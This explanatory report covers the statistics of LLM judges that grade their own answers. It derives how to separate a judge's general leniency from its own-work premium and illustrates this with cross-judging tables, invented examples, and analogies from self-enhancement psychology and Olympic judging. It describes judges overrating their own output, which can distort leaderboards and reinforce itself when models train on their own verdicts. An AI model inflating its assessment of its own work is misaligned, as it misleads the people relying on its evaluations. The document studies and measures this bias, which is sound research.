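# Separating an LLM judge's general leniency from its favouring of its own work

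## What a cross-judging study records

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and an LLM judge is an LLM used to grade answers. It receives a question, one or more answers and usually some criteria, and it returns a score, a ranking or a choice, often with a written explanation. According to *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), people began using LLM judges because older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE often miss fluency, coherence and creativity, while human annotation is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the first systematic comparison of these judges with people. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

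Models often grade their own answers, partly because models that are good at a task also tend to be good at judging it. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on mathematics, factual questions and code, and found that models with higher task accuracy were also more accurate judges (correlations of 0.71 to 0.90). Anyone who wants the best available judge will therefore probably pick one of the models being evaluated, or a close relative. The benchmark *Arena-Hard-Auto*, for example, uses GPT-4-Turbo as its default judge and ranks other OpenAI models with it. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that the benchmark ranked GPT models slightly higher than human preferences would, and Anthropic's Claude models lower.

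The same overlap occurs in training. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) point to reward modelling, where a model's scores steer training, and to self-refinement, where a model criticises and rewrites its own drafts. A cross-judging study creates the overlap deliberately. Several models answer the same questions, and then each judges all the answers, including its own.

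### The score table

The result is a square table with judges as rows and authors as columns, where "author" means the model that wrote the answer. Each cell holds the mean score that one judge gave one author over all the questions. The diagonal holds the mean score each model gave its own answers.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, ran a study of this kind with five models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that range from travel writing to mathematics. Judges scored on a scale from 1 to 10. These are the means:

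| Judge | Gemini's answers | GPT's answers | Claude's answers | Llama's answers | Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | **9.88** | 9.71 | 9.62 | 8.58 | 7.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | **8.67** | 7.91 | 6.90 | 6.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 8.49 | **8.52** | 7.26 | 5.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.81 | 9.06 | **8.71** | 8.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.91 | 7.96 | 7.87 | **8.02** |

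Each row shows the mean scores one judge gave to every model, and each column shows the mean scores one model received from all five judges. The Llama judge's means were all at least 8.39, while the GPT judge's were all at most 8.67. The three judges whose scores varied most all ranked Qwen's answers last, but Qwen's own row puts it in a tie with Gemini for first. Zhu and colleagues correctly call this pattern consistent with self-preference. However, the means in Qwen's row range only from 7.87 to 8.02, each with a margin of error of about 0.16. A judge that could hardly tell the models apart would produce much the same tie without favouring any of them.

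In some studies, the judge doesn't give absolute scores like these but ranks a whole list of answers from best to worst, or chooses between two answers at a time. Absolute scores can also come from a checklist, where the judge answers yes or no on each criterion and the score is the share of criteria met. All of these results fill a square table. With rankings, each cell holds a mean rank, and with pairwise choices it holds the share of comparisons that an author won under a given judge.

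Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, collected both scores and rankings. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each judge then saw all eight answers to a question together, without names and in random order. It scored every answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and then ranked all eight with no ties. The instructions did not require the ranking to follow the scores. Each ranking implies a set of pairwise choices, since the judge preferred the answer in third place, for example, to each of the five below it.

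*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used real pairwise choices, with four model families as both judges and authors. (A family is a group of models from one developer or line, such as Llama or Qwen.) Every judge saw every pair of answers twice, once in each order, because many judges favour whichever answer comes first. No judge graded its own output, so the diagonal of the table records how judges treated work by other models in their own family.

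Absolute scores and pairwise choices can disagree. Li and colleagues note that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet not choose the first when it sees them side by side. Pairwise choices can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Absolute scores are the natural place to start here, because even a lenient judge has to rank some answer last, so a ranking can't show its leniency.

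### What goes into a score

An additive model treats each score in the table as a sum of separate parts. In words:

*score of judge i for author j = overall mean + leniency of i + quality effect of j + own-work premium of i (only when i = j) + noise*

In symbols, for a panel of *n* models that all write and all judge:

sᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + qⱼ + eᵢⱼ, when i and j are different models

sᵢᵢ = μ + aᵢ + qᵢ + pᵢ + eᵢᵢ, on the diagonal

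**Leniency** is how much higher a judge scores other models' work than the rest of the panel scores that same work. A strict judge has negative leniency. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) measures judge generosity more simply, as the mean score an agent gives its peers, and finds across twelve agents that the ones with better work were stricter (a correlation of −0.685). Some of that may be real severity, but the best agent's peers are also a slightly weaker group than anyone else's, because they don't include the best agent. If one of the twelve agents produced work a full point above the others' average, it would give its peers a mean about 0.09 lower than an average agent gives, even if both were equally strict. Comparing judges on identical work removes this effect.

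The term aᵢ in the equation measures a judge's leniency relative to the average of the whole panel, including that judge. Leniency as defined in this report is relative to the other judges only, so in a panel of n judges it equals aᵢ multiplied by n/(n − 1). In a panel of five, a judge with aᵢ = 0.4 is 0.5 points more lenient than the average of the other four.

The **quality effect** qⱼ is how far an author's work scores above or below the average author's, after the model adjusts for who was judging. It reflects only this panel's judgments, and the table doesn't show whether it matches correctness or what human readers would prefer.

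The **own-work premium** pᵢ is the part of a judge's score for its own work, on the diagonal, that neither the judge's leniency nor the quality effect explains. It can be negative. "Own" means only that the same underlying model wrote the answer, and Panickssery and colleagues explicitly do not credit the models with any notion of a self. The premium is a pattern in scores, and a judge can show one without recognising its own text.

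The noise term eᵢⱼ includes everything else, even some effects that are not random. Awuni and colleagues write a fuller equation with an interaction term for every cell, so that a Llama judge could score Gemma's answers especially high. The simpler model keeps that term only on the diagonal, so it assumes, in effect, that judges don't favour or penalise particular rivals. This is a strong assumption when some of the rivals are related models.

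Suppose the overall mean is 7.0, and a judge with leniency aᵢ = 0.4 writes answers slightly below average (a quality effect of −0.3) and adds a premium of 0.5 to its own work. It scores its own work at 7.0 + 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 7.6 and a rival with a quality effect of +0.3 at 7.0 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 7.7. The judge scores the rival higher despite favouring itself by half a point. The premium can't be read directly from the judge's row or its diagonal cell. Comparing its score for its own work with its scores for rivals mixes the premium with differences in quality, and comparing it with its peers' scores for the same work mixes the premium with differences in leniency.

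The leniency effects aᵢ and quality effects qⱼ are meaningful only relative to those of the other judges and authors. Adding 1 to every aᵢ and subtracting 1 from μ leaves every predicted score unchanged, so the two versions cannot be distinguished using any amount of data. The same is true of the qⱼ. The usual remedy is to require the aᵢ to sum to zero across judges and the qⱼ to sum to zero across authors. μ is then the average of the table with the premiums taken out, which is slightly lower than the plain average of all the cells if the premiums are positive. A panel of uniformly generous judges can therefore have the same leniency figures as a panel of uniformly harsh ones. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about their own model, in which any bias that all the judges share becomes part of the panel's mean score.

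This shifting of constants doesn't affect the premium, because moving a point from μ to the judges leaves pᵢ unchanged. But the premium still depends on which judges are on the panel. If all the other judges mark down a style that one model writes in, that model's quality effect comes out too low, and an even-handed score that it gives its own work will look like a premium.

### How the question arose

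The early reports did not separate a judge's general leniency from its favouring of its own work. Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology and compared the win rates that LLM judges and human judges gave to models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But these judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues said that they had too little data, and that the differences were too small, to establish a bias.

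A year later, Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then judge the summaries. The models disproportionately favoured their own. One of the study's arguments already uses a second judge as the baseline. If model A gives its own summary a 60% chance of being better than model B's, and model B gives its own a 40% chance, the two judges agree, and a difference in quality could explain both figures. In the study, the two figures added up to more than 100%, so at least one judge in each pair was biased towards its own summary, whichever summary was better. The effect was less uniform when the models rated summaries one at a time, as Llama 2 gave all the sources fairly similar scores.

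A strong model may be right to prefer its own answers. Chen and colleagues tested this on tasks with checkable solutions, including a set of competition mathematics problems. In cases where only one of the two answers was right and the largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own, its own was the right one about 97% of the time. Most of the preference was therefore deserved, but when the model was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time.

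*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formalises the objection by writing a judge's score as true quality plus bias, using the combined verdict of three other models as a stand-in for true quality. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against Llama's, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. Llama gave Qwen 50.0% on the same answers, so Qwen appears to favour itself slightly. But the three outside models gave Qwen 54.5%, so by this measure it slightly underrated its own answers.

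Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) introduced severity to the discussion in *Play Favorites*. They objected that comparing a judge with a human grader goes wrong if one is more generous overall, so they added a separate term for each judge's general level of scoring. With this term included, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers too high, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low.

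Studies from 2026 disagree about how much self-preference remains after controls. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran four earlier experiments. Where a judge had preferred its own wrong answer, they replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge often preferred the replacement too, and about half of the earlier results lost their statistical significance. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that seven of ten judges gave their own work higher marks than other models' work. After they adjusted for the judges' severity and the quality of the work, the average advantage fell to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, or to 0.003 points when they excluded two judges that barely used the scale.

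Ansari and colleagues, by contrast, found that all eight judges ranked their own medical answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The materials may explain part of the difference, because Chae and colleagues' judges graded selections of ready-made story elements and had no prose of their own to find familiar. Familiarity is a plausible cause of the bias, since *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that judges overrate text they find easy to predict, whether or not they wrote it.

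### Why the distinction matters in practice

If one lenient judge grades every contestant, every score rises by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change, so anyone who only needs the ranking can ignore the leniency. Leniency causes errors when different judges grade different contestants, or when a score has to clear a fixed pass mark. Subtracting it corrects both errors and puts the scores on a common scale.

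Self-preference raises only one contestant's score, so it can change who wins. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, estimate that it moves scores on HealthBench, a test of medical chat answers, by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself there by about 4 points relative to a group of judges. Gaps between leading models are often smaller than that. Awuni and colleagues measured an average lift of 6.7 percentage points for work from a judge's own model family. For scale, they compared it with the median gap of 1.09 points between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard. The two figures come from different data, so the comparison does not show that any particular ranking is wrong.

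The premium can also reinforce itself in training. Pombal and colleagues warn that a model that learns from its own verdicts may get better at satisfying its own preferences without getting better at the task. Constant leniency has no such effect when training depends only on which of two answers scored higher, because it raises both scores equally.

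## Why the two obvious comparisons mislead

The two obvious ways to look for self-preference in a score table compare a diagonal entry, which is a judge's score for its own work, with the rest of its column or the rest of its row. The **own-versus-peers gap**, which uses the column, is the judge's score for its own work minus the other judges' mean score for that work. The **own-versus-rivals gap**, which uses the row, is the judge's score for its own work minus the mean score it gives the other authors' work.

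Much of the research on self-preference rests on one of these comparisons, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues sort earlier studies by which one they use. Panickssery and colleagues use the row comparison, setting a model's own summaries against other models'. Zheng and colleagues use the column comparison, with human verdicts in place of the peers' verdicts. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues describe the row comparison as the typical one.

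### What each gap contains

Leaving noise aside, the additive model has judge i giving its own work μ + aᵢ + qᵢ + pᵢ. Another judge, k, gives the same work μ + aₖ + qᵢ. Subtracting the average over all the other judges removes μ and qᵢ, and leaves pᵢ + aᵢ minus the other judges' average leniency effect. The leniency effects sum to zero across the panel, so those of the other n − 1 judges must sum to −aᵢ, and their average is −aᵢ/(n − 1). Therefore:

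*own-versus-peers gap of i* = pᵢ + aᵢ × n/(n − 1)

The term after the plus sign is the judge's leniency relative to the other judges, so this gap is the premium plus that leniency. Answer quality cancels out because all the judges scored the same answers.

Along the row, judge i gives rival j's work μ + aᵢ + qⱼ. Subtracting the average over all the rivals removes μ and aᵢ, and the same reasoning about sums gives:

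*own-versus-rivals gap of i* = pᵢ + qᵢ × n/(n − 1)

Leniency cancels out this time because one judge gave all the scores. The result still combines the premium with the difference between the author's quality and the average quality of the other authors.

The factor n/(n − 1) arises because each gap compares a model with an average that excludes it. The factor is 2 in a panel of two, 1.33 in a panel of four and 1.09 in a panel of twelve. A larger panel therefore reduces the distortion only slightly. Asking more questions reduces the noise but not the distortion.

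### A worked example with four models

Suppose that four models, A, B, C and D, answer the same questions and score all the answers out of 10. These are the mean scores:

| Judge | A's answers | B's answers | C's answers | D's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **7.5** | 8.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| B | 6.5 | **7.6** | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| C | 6.0 | 6.5 | **5.9** | 4.5 |
| D | 6.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 | **4.5** |

The numbers are invented and follow the additive model with μ = 6.0 and no noise. A is a lenient judge (aᵢ = +1.0), B is average, and C and D are strict (−0.5). B writes the best answers, with a quality effect of +1.0, followed by A (+0.5), C (−0.5) and D (−1.0). Only B and C favour their own work, with premiums of 0.6 and 0.9 respectively.

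| Model | Premium built in | Own-versus-peers gap | Own-versus-rivals gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1.33 | +0.67 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.60 | +1.93 |
| C | 0.9 | +0.23 | +0.23 |
| D | 0 | −0.67 | −1.33 |

A looks by far the most biased judge when measured by the own-versus-peers gap. It gives its own answers 7.5, while the other three judges give them 6.5, 6.0 and 6.0, an average of 6.17. But A scores the other models' answers just as generously, so the whole gap of 1.33 is due to leniency. B's gap is accurate only because B's leniency is average. C has the largest premium of the four but looks almost unbiased, because its strictness cancels most of what it adds to its own scores.

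B looks the most biased on the own-versus-rivals gap, which is more than three times its real premium, because its answers really are better than the others. Every judge in the table scores them highest. C again looks nearly neutral, this time because its answers are below average and the premium only lifts them to about the level of its rivals'. Spiliopoulou and colleagues show the same effect in simulated data by holding a judge's bias fixed and varying only the quality of its answers. When the answers are weak, the judge's scores for itself and for others are similar, which hides the bias, and when they are strong, the gap is much larger than the bias.

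Checking whether the two gaps agree doesn't help. C's gaps are both +0.23, far from 0.9. Subtracting one gap from the other cancels the premium and leaves (aᵢ − qᵢ) × n/(n − 1), so agreement shows only that a model's leniency as a judge matches its quality as an author. Both of D's gaps wrongly suggest that it underrates itself. D is a strict judge, and it gives its own poor answers the same scores it would give equally poor answers from other models.

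Either gap does correctly show whether the models favour their own work on average. Leniency and quality effects each sum to zero across the panel, so averaging the gaps over all the models cancels them. Both columns of gaps above average 0.375, as do the four premiums. The effects cancel only if every model is both a judge and an author.

In Chae and colleagues' blind experiment, which provides a check on real data, the ten judges' own-versus-rivals gaps average 0.18 points, the same as the adjusted estimate for the whole panel. The adjustment still matters for deciding which judges are biased.

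### The two gaps in published results

In Zhu and colleagues' five-model table, the two gaps have opposite signs for two of the judges. GPT-5.2 scored its own answers 0.06 points below the other judges' mean for them, which looks fair, but 1.4 points above its own mean for its rivals, the largest such gap in the table. Llama 3.3 70B scored its own answers 1.06 points above the other judges' mean for them but 0.10 points below its own mean for its rivals. The algebra predicts roughly this contradiction, because GPT-5.2 is a strict judge whose answers the others rate highly, while Llama is a generous judge whose answers they rate lower.

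The medical study by Ansari and colleagues reports both kinds of comparison. Its Answer Score Bias is the own-versus-peers gap on a scale from 0 to 5. Its Own-Answer Win Rate, a row comparison based on rankings, is the share of rival answers that a judge placed below its own. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest Answer Score Bias of the eight judges, at −0.75, but ranked its own answers above 93.7% of its rivals'. Qwen 3.5 122B had a bias of +0.64 and a win rate of only 30.2%. The panel as a whole placed Terra's answers second and Qwen's seventh, which accounts for much of the difference in win rates. Terra's score gap is most likely negative because it scores all the models severely. Too little data does not explain the gap, since its 95% interval runs only from −0.79 to −0.71.

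Another part of the same study is close to a controlled experiment on the row comparison. The eight models each played a doctor in 200 simulated consultations, and judges scored the conversations at four lengths, from two turns to eight. The panel ranked Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations first overall at two turns and last at eight. Qwen's win rate for its own work fell from 72.6%, the highest of the eight, to 29.9%, the second lowest. Claude Opus 5's rose from 51.6% to 88.4% as its conversations improved relative to the others. Using the win rate to measure bias would make Qwen look like the most biased judge at two turns and the second least biased at eight. Yet at every length, the Qwen judge ranked its own conversations higher than the outside judges did.

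Chae and colleagues found large row gaps in both directions. On their seven-point scale, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections of story elements 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, GPT-5.5 0.86 higher and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51 higher. Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower than others', and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 0.90 lower. All five differences were statistically significant, but Chae and colleagues attribute the raw gaps largely to the quality of the selections, rather than to judges favouring or disfavouring their own work. Nearly every judge put Kimi's selections among the best, and the weak selectors got low scores from most judges, including themselves.

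### When weaker authors are more generous judges

The errors become harder to spot when leniency and quality are related, and *Agents-as-Peers* suggests that they may be. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote 35 questions. All twelve then answered all 420 questions and scored every answer from 1 to 10. Excluding self-scores, this gives 55,440 judgments (12 × 420 × 11). The models repeated the judging under three conditions, which differed in whether they were told which model wrote each answer and whether the answers were shuffled or in a fixed order. The main results come from the condition with shuffled answers and no names.

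*Agents-as-Peers* reports a self-minus-peer gap for each model, which is the same as the own-versus-peers gap. It was positive for most of the twelve models and near zero or negative for several. The paper treats the gap as descriptive only, because it doesn't separate a judge's preference for its own style, or recognition of its own text, from differences in severity. It reports each judge's generosity separately, which revealed the negative correlation (−0.685) between a model's generosity as a judge and the quality of its own work.

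This correlation matters because leniency is one of the two parts of the own-versus-peers gap. If weak authors tend to be lenient judges, their leniency inflates their gaps, and they look self-favouring whether or not they are. Strong authors tend to be strict, which lowers their gaps. Suppose two models both have a premium of 0.3. The stronger model is half a point stricter than the other judges and writes answers half a point better than the other authors' answers. The weaker model is half a point more lenient and writes answers half a point worse. The own-versus-peers gap is then −0.2 for the strong model and +0.8 for the weak one, and the own-versus-rivals gap is +0.8 for the strong model and −0.2 for the weak one. A researcher using the first gap could conclude that self-preference is a failing of weak models, and a researcher using the second could conclude that it is a failing of strong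 ones, although the two models favour themselves equally.

It is less certain how much of the −0.685 correlation reflects real differences in severity, because a strong model also has slightly weaker peers to score. If leniency and quality were unrelated and equally spread out, this effect alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18 in a panel of twelve. To produce the observed correlation this way, quality would have to vary about ten times as much as leniency, which seems unlikely given that the study found marked differences in severity. But with only twelve models, a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.90 to −0.18, so the data only just exclude the peer effect as the whole explanation, even if leniency and quality are equally spread out. *Agents-as-Peers* declines to conclude that stronger models are inherently harsher judges.

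The study also fitted an additive model with a severity term for each judge, but used it only to test the ranking of the twelve models. Adjusting for severity hardly changed the ranking (the rank correlation between the raw and adjusted versions was 0.993), because any two models' peer scores share ten of their eleven judges, so one severe judge affects both almost equally. Severity still matters for the self-minus-peer gap, where a model's own severity as a judge counts in full.

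Leniency may also help to explain why, in the study, the models' scores for themselves tracked accuracy less closely than their peers' scores did. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the peers' mean scores correlated with the models' actual accuracy at 0.904, and the self-scores at only 0.538. A self-score contains the judge's general leniency as well as any self-preference. If the less accurate models are the more generous judges, self-scores would track accuracy poorly even if no model favoured its own work.

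### The same problem in people's ratings of themselves

Psychologists ran into this problem decades earlier, in research on self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself too favourably. In *Self as the Target and the Perceiver*, Kwan, Diaz and colleagues (2011) trace two traditions of measuring it. In the first, which began with Leon Festinger's social-comparison theory (1954), people count as self-enhancers if they rate themselves higher than they rate others, which is the own-versus-rivals gap. In the second, which goes back to Gordon Allport's notion of self-insight (1937), they count as self-enhancers if they rate themselves higher than others rate them, which is the own-versus-peers gap.

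Kwan and colleagues illustrate the conflict with four friends who audition for a singing group. One of them, Avani, says that she was bad and the others were much worse. The judges give her 10 out of 10. The social-comparison measure classes her as a self-enhancer because she rates herself above her friends, but the self-insight measure classes her as the opposite because she rates herself below the judges' score. She is an excellent singer with a low opinion of everybody. Her friend Bharati praises all four performances, including her own, and gets a 6. The self-insight measure would class Bharati as a self-enhancer, although she rates everyone generously.

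Kwan, John, Kenny, Bond and Robins (2004) resolved the conflict in *Reconceptualizing Individual Differences in Self-Enhancement Bias*. They started from the social relations model, which splits one person's rating of another into components. Kenny (2020) explains these in *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception* with the example of a fan, Dave, rating the singer Beyoncé's talent. The **perceiver effect** is how talented Dave finds singers in general, compared with what other fans think of them. The **target effect** is how talented fans in general find Beyoncé, compared with the average singer. The **relationship effect** is Dave's particular view of Beyoncé, which is left after removing the other two effects.

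The original model left self-ratings out when estimating these effects. The 2004 paper brought them in by treating a self-rating as a case in which the perceiver and the target are the same person. A self-rating is then a constant plus the person's perceiver effect, the person's target effect and a unique remainder, and only the remainder counts as self-enhancement. The terms correspond closely to those of a score table:

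| People rating people | Models scoring models |
|---|---|
| Perceiver effect | Leniency |
| Target effect | Quality effect |
| Unique remainder in the self-rating | Own-work premium |
| Social-comparison measure | Own-versus-rivals gap |
| Self-insight measure | Own-versus-peers gap |

The derivation also showed that the social-comparison measure still contains the target effect and the self-insight measure still contains the perceiver effect. Kenny concludes that each measure correctly removes one effect but wrongly ignores the other. The remedy is to subtract both. This changed some substantive findings. In *Conceptualizing and Assessing Self-Enhancement Bias* (2008), the social-comparison measure was associated with good psychological adjustment, but the link disappeared after the researchers controlled for the target effect. People who rated themselves above others had seemed better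 adjusted, apparently because others thought well of them too.

Subtracting the two effects in full assumes that people apply their usual standards to themselves. Kenny (2021) doubts this for human raters. In a meta-analysis of 24 studies with 2,992 participants, Kenny and Tessa West found that, on average, only 0.79 of the perceiver effect and 0.64 of the target effect carried over into self-ratings. At those rates, someone who rates others one point more generously than average would add only 0.79 points to a self-rating, and subtracting the whole point would wrongly give a self-enhancement of −0.21. The additive model for LLM judges also assumes full carry-over. That assumption is probably safer for LLM judges, at least when they see unlabelled answers in random order, because a judge would have to recognise its own answer to apply a different standard to it.

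### Sports judges and their compatriots

Researchers have long studied a similar bias in sports judging, where judges favour athletes from their own country. Zitzewitz (2006) found that judges in Olympic winter sports score their compatriots higher than the other judges do, which is an own-versus-peers gap. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, analysed 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, where judges mark each run out of 100. Before the 2018/19 season, judges gave compatriots 0.43 points more than the rest of the panel did in men's competitions, and 0.58 more in women's. Judges might show such a gap because they are generous to everyone, so Krumer and colleagues also compared each judge's scores for compatriots with the same judge's scores for other athletes, while holding the performance fixed. The bias remained significant, but it became mostly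 insignificant after the sport began to discard the highest and lowest score for each run.

A comparison along the row would have misled in this sport too. Athletes with a compatriot on the panel scored higher on average than athletes without one, both before and after the rule change. This suggests that the judges tend to come from countries with strong skiers, and a judge from such a country will give compatriots high marks because they ski well.

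Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013-2016 Olympic Cycle*, include leniency in their model. They treat each mark as the sum of the performance's quality (estimated by the panel's median mark), the judge's general harshness or generosity, a bonus for compatriots, a penalty for the compatriots' closest competitors, and error. They found no penalty for competitors in any discipline, and no bonus in trampoline or acrobatics. In men's artistic gymnastics, the bonus was about half the standard deviation of an average judge's error, or roughly 0.1 points on a routine worth 8.5 out of 10. Most judges' general harshness or generosity was below 0.02 points, but for some it reached 0.2. If a judge that generous marked a compatriot, leniency would contribute about twice as much as national bias to the gap between that mark and the rest of the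 panel's.

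## Computing leniency and the own-work premium from a score table

A judge's scores for other models' work contain its leniency but not its own-work premium. The leniency can therefore come from those scores, and subtracting it from the own-versus-peers gap leaves the premium. In a complete table, where every model answers every question and every judge scores every answer, the calculation takes four steps for each judge:

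1. Take each of the other authors in turn. From the judge's mean score for that author's work, subtract the mean of the remaining judges' scores for it, leaving out the author's score for itself.
2. Average these differences. The result is the judge's leniency.
3. Take the judge's own-versus-peers gap, which is its score for its own work minus the other judges' mean score for that work.
4. Subtract the leniency from the gap. The result is the own-work premium.

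In the four-model example, judge A gave B's answers 8.0. C and D both gave them 6.5, and B's score for itself is excluded, so the difference is +1.5. A gave C's answers 6.5, against an average of 5.25 from B and D, and gave D's answers 6.0, against an average of 4.75 from B and C, so both differences are +1.25. The three differences average +1.33. A's own-versus-peers gap is also +1.33, so its premium is zero.

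| Judge | On A's answers | On B's answers | On C's answers | On D's answers | Leniency | Own-versus-peers gap | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +1.50 | +1.25 | +1.25 | +1.33 | +1.33 | 0 |
| B | +0.50 | – | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.60 | 0.6 |
| C | −0.25 | −0.75 | – | −1.00 | −0.67 | +0.23 | 0.9 |
| D | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.00 | – | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0 |

The last column matches the premiums built into the example. C favours its own work more than any other judge does, even though it looked almost neutral on both raw gaps.

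The differences within a row vary, even though the example has no noise, because each one leaves out a different judge. On B's answers, A's score is compared only with those of C and D, the two strict judges. A's other two comparisons include B, whose leniency is average. Across the row, each of the other judges is left out exactly once, so they all carry equal weight in the leniency figure.

*Agents-as-Peers* measures generosity by comparing the mean scores that judges give to other models' work. This is quicker, but it can mislead because each judge's mean leaves out a different author. In the example, D scores A's answers and C's answers each half a point lower than B does, and these are the only answers that both judge as outsiders. Yet D looks more generous because its mean score for other models' work is 5.83, while B's is 5.67.

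In *Interpersonal Perception*, Kenny (2020) similarly defines the perceiver effect, psychology's counterpart of leniency, as a person's average rating of the others minus the average of everyone's ratings of one another. The standard formula for such designs also corrects for what each average leaves out, and it is the same as steps 1 and 2 apart from a constant factor.

### Leniency against the other judges or against the whole panel

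A's leniency is +1.33 here, but its aᵢ in the example is +1.0 because aᵢ compares A with the whole panel, including A itself. The leniency figure is larger by a factor of n/(n − 1), which is 4/3 for a panel of four.

Either figure fairly describes A's leniency, but step 4 requires the larger one because the own-versus-peers gap also compares A with the other three. Subtracting 1.0 from the gap of 1.33 would give A a false premium of 0.33.

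Published figures use both conventions. Zhu and colleagues measure each judge's bias towards each model against the mean of the whole panel, including that judge. On MT-Bench, they report a bias of −1.04 for GPT-5.2 judging Qwen's answers. Measured against the other four judges, the bias is −1.30. One of those four is Qwen, which gave its own answers 8.02, well above the other judges' mean for them. Excluding that score, as step 1 requires, changes the bias to −1.09.

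### The same answer by least squares

In a complete table, the four steps give exactly the least-squares estimates of μ, aᵢ, qⱼ and pᵢ, which are the values that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the table and the additive model's predictions. Each premium appears in only one cell, on the diagonal, so it can take whatever value makes the model fit that cell perfectly. The diagonal cells therefore don't affect the estimates of leniency and quality, which come from the other n(n − 1) cells.

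Let rᵢ be the mean of judge i's row without the diagonal cell, cᵢ the mean of the same model's column without the diagonal cell, and g the mean of all the cells off the diagonal. The least-squares solution reproduces these means exactly. As in the derivation of the two gaps, the other authors' quality effects average −qᵢ/(n − 1) and the other judges' leniency effects average −aᵢ/(n − 1), so:

rᵢ = μ + aᵢ − qᵢ/(n − 1)

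cᵢ = μ + qᵢ − aᵢ/(n − 1)

and g = μ. Adding the two lines and rearranging gives

aᵢ + qᵢ = (n − 1)/(n − 2) × (rᵢ + cᵢ − 2g)

Without a premium, the model would predict a score of g + aᵢ + qᵢ for the judge's own work. The premium is the actual score minus that prediction:

pᵢ = sᵢᵢ − (n − 1)/(n − 2) × (rᵢ + cᵢ) + n/(n − 2) × g

In a panel of four, the two fractions are 1.5 and 2. Judge B's row mean of 5.67 and column mean of 7.0 add up to 12.67, and g is 6.0. Judge B's premium is 7.6 − 1.5 × 12.67 + 2 × 6.0 = 0.6.

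A simpler version of the formula shows why the four steps agree with it. Let hᵢ be the mean of the scores that the other models give one another's work, with self-scores left out. Steps 1 and 2 use each of those scores exactly once, with equal weight, so the leniency is rᵢ − hᵢ. The own-versus-peers gap is sᵢᵢ − cᵢ. Subtracting one from the other gives

pᵢ = sᵢᵢ − rᵢ − cᵢ + hᵢ

and replacing hᵢ with (n × g − rᵢ − cᵢ)/(n − 2), which is the same quantity, brings back the closed form. The equality is a matter of arithmetic, so it also holds for noisy data.

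*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula. Nine models each carried out 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial AI agent, and three judges scored all the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which model had produced them. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models. For each of these two, the paper takes the difference between the judge's score for itself and its mean score for the other models, then subtracts the same difference calculated from the peer judges' scores. In the notation above, that is (sᵢᵢ − rᵢ) − (cᵢ − hᵢ), which has the same terms in a different order.

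Brueckner and colleagues calculate that, after correcting for its general severity, Sol favoured its own work by 0.83 points, about twice the distance between first and second place in their ranking. Sol gave its own work a mean of 7.90, while the other two judges gave it 8.20 and 8.01, so its own-versus-peers gap is about −0.2. Sol marked the other authors down by more than that relative to the other judges, by between 0.37 and 1.82 points depending on the author.

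*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, subtracts the other two judges' mean score for each answer from the judge's score. It then compares the average difference on the judge's own work with the average on work by other companies' models. Averaging the scores before subtracting would give the same result if the data were complete. The lift on own work was slightly above zero for all three judges, and the pooled lift was 0.035 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.056).

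### Why two models are not enough

Step 1 doesn't work with only two models. When A judges B's answers, the only other judge is B, and B's score for itself doesn't count, so there is no score to compare A's with. The closed form also fails, because n − 2 is zero.

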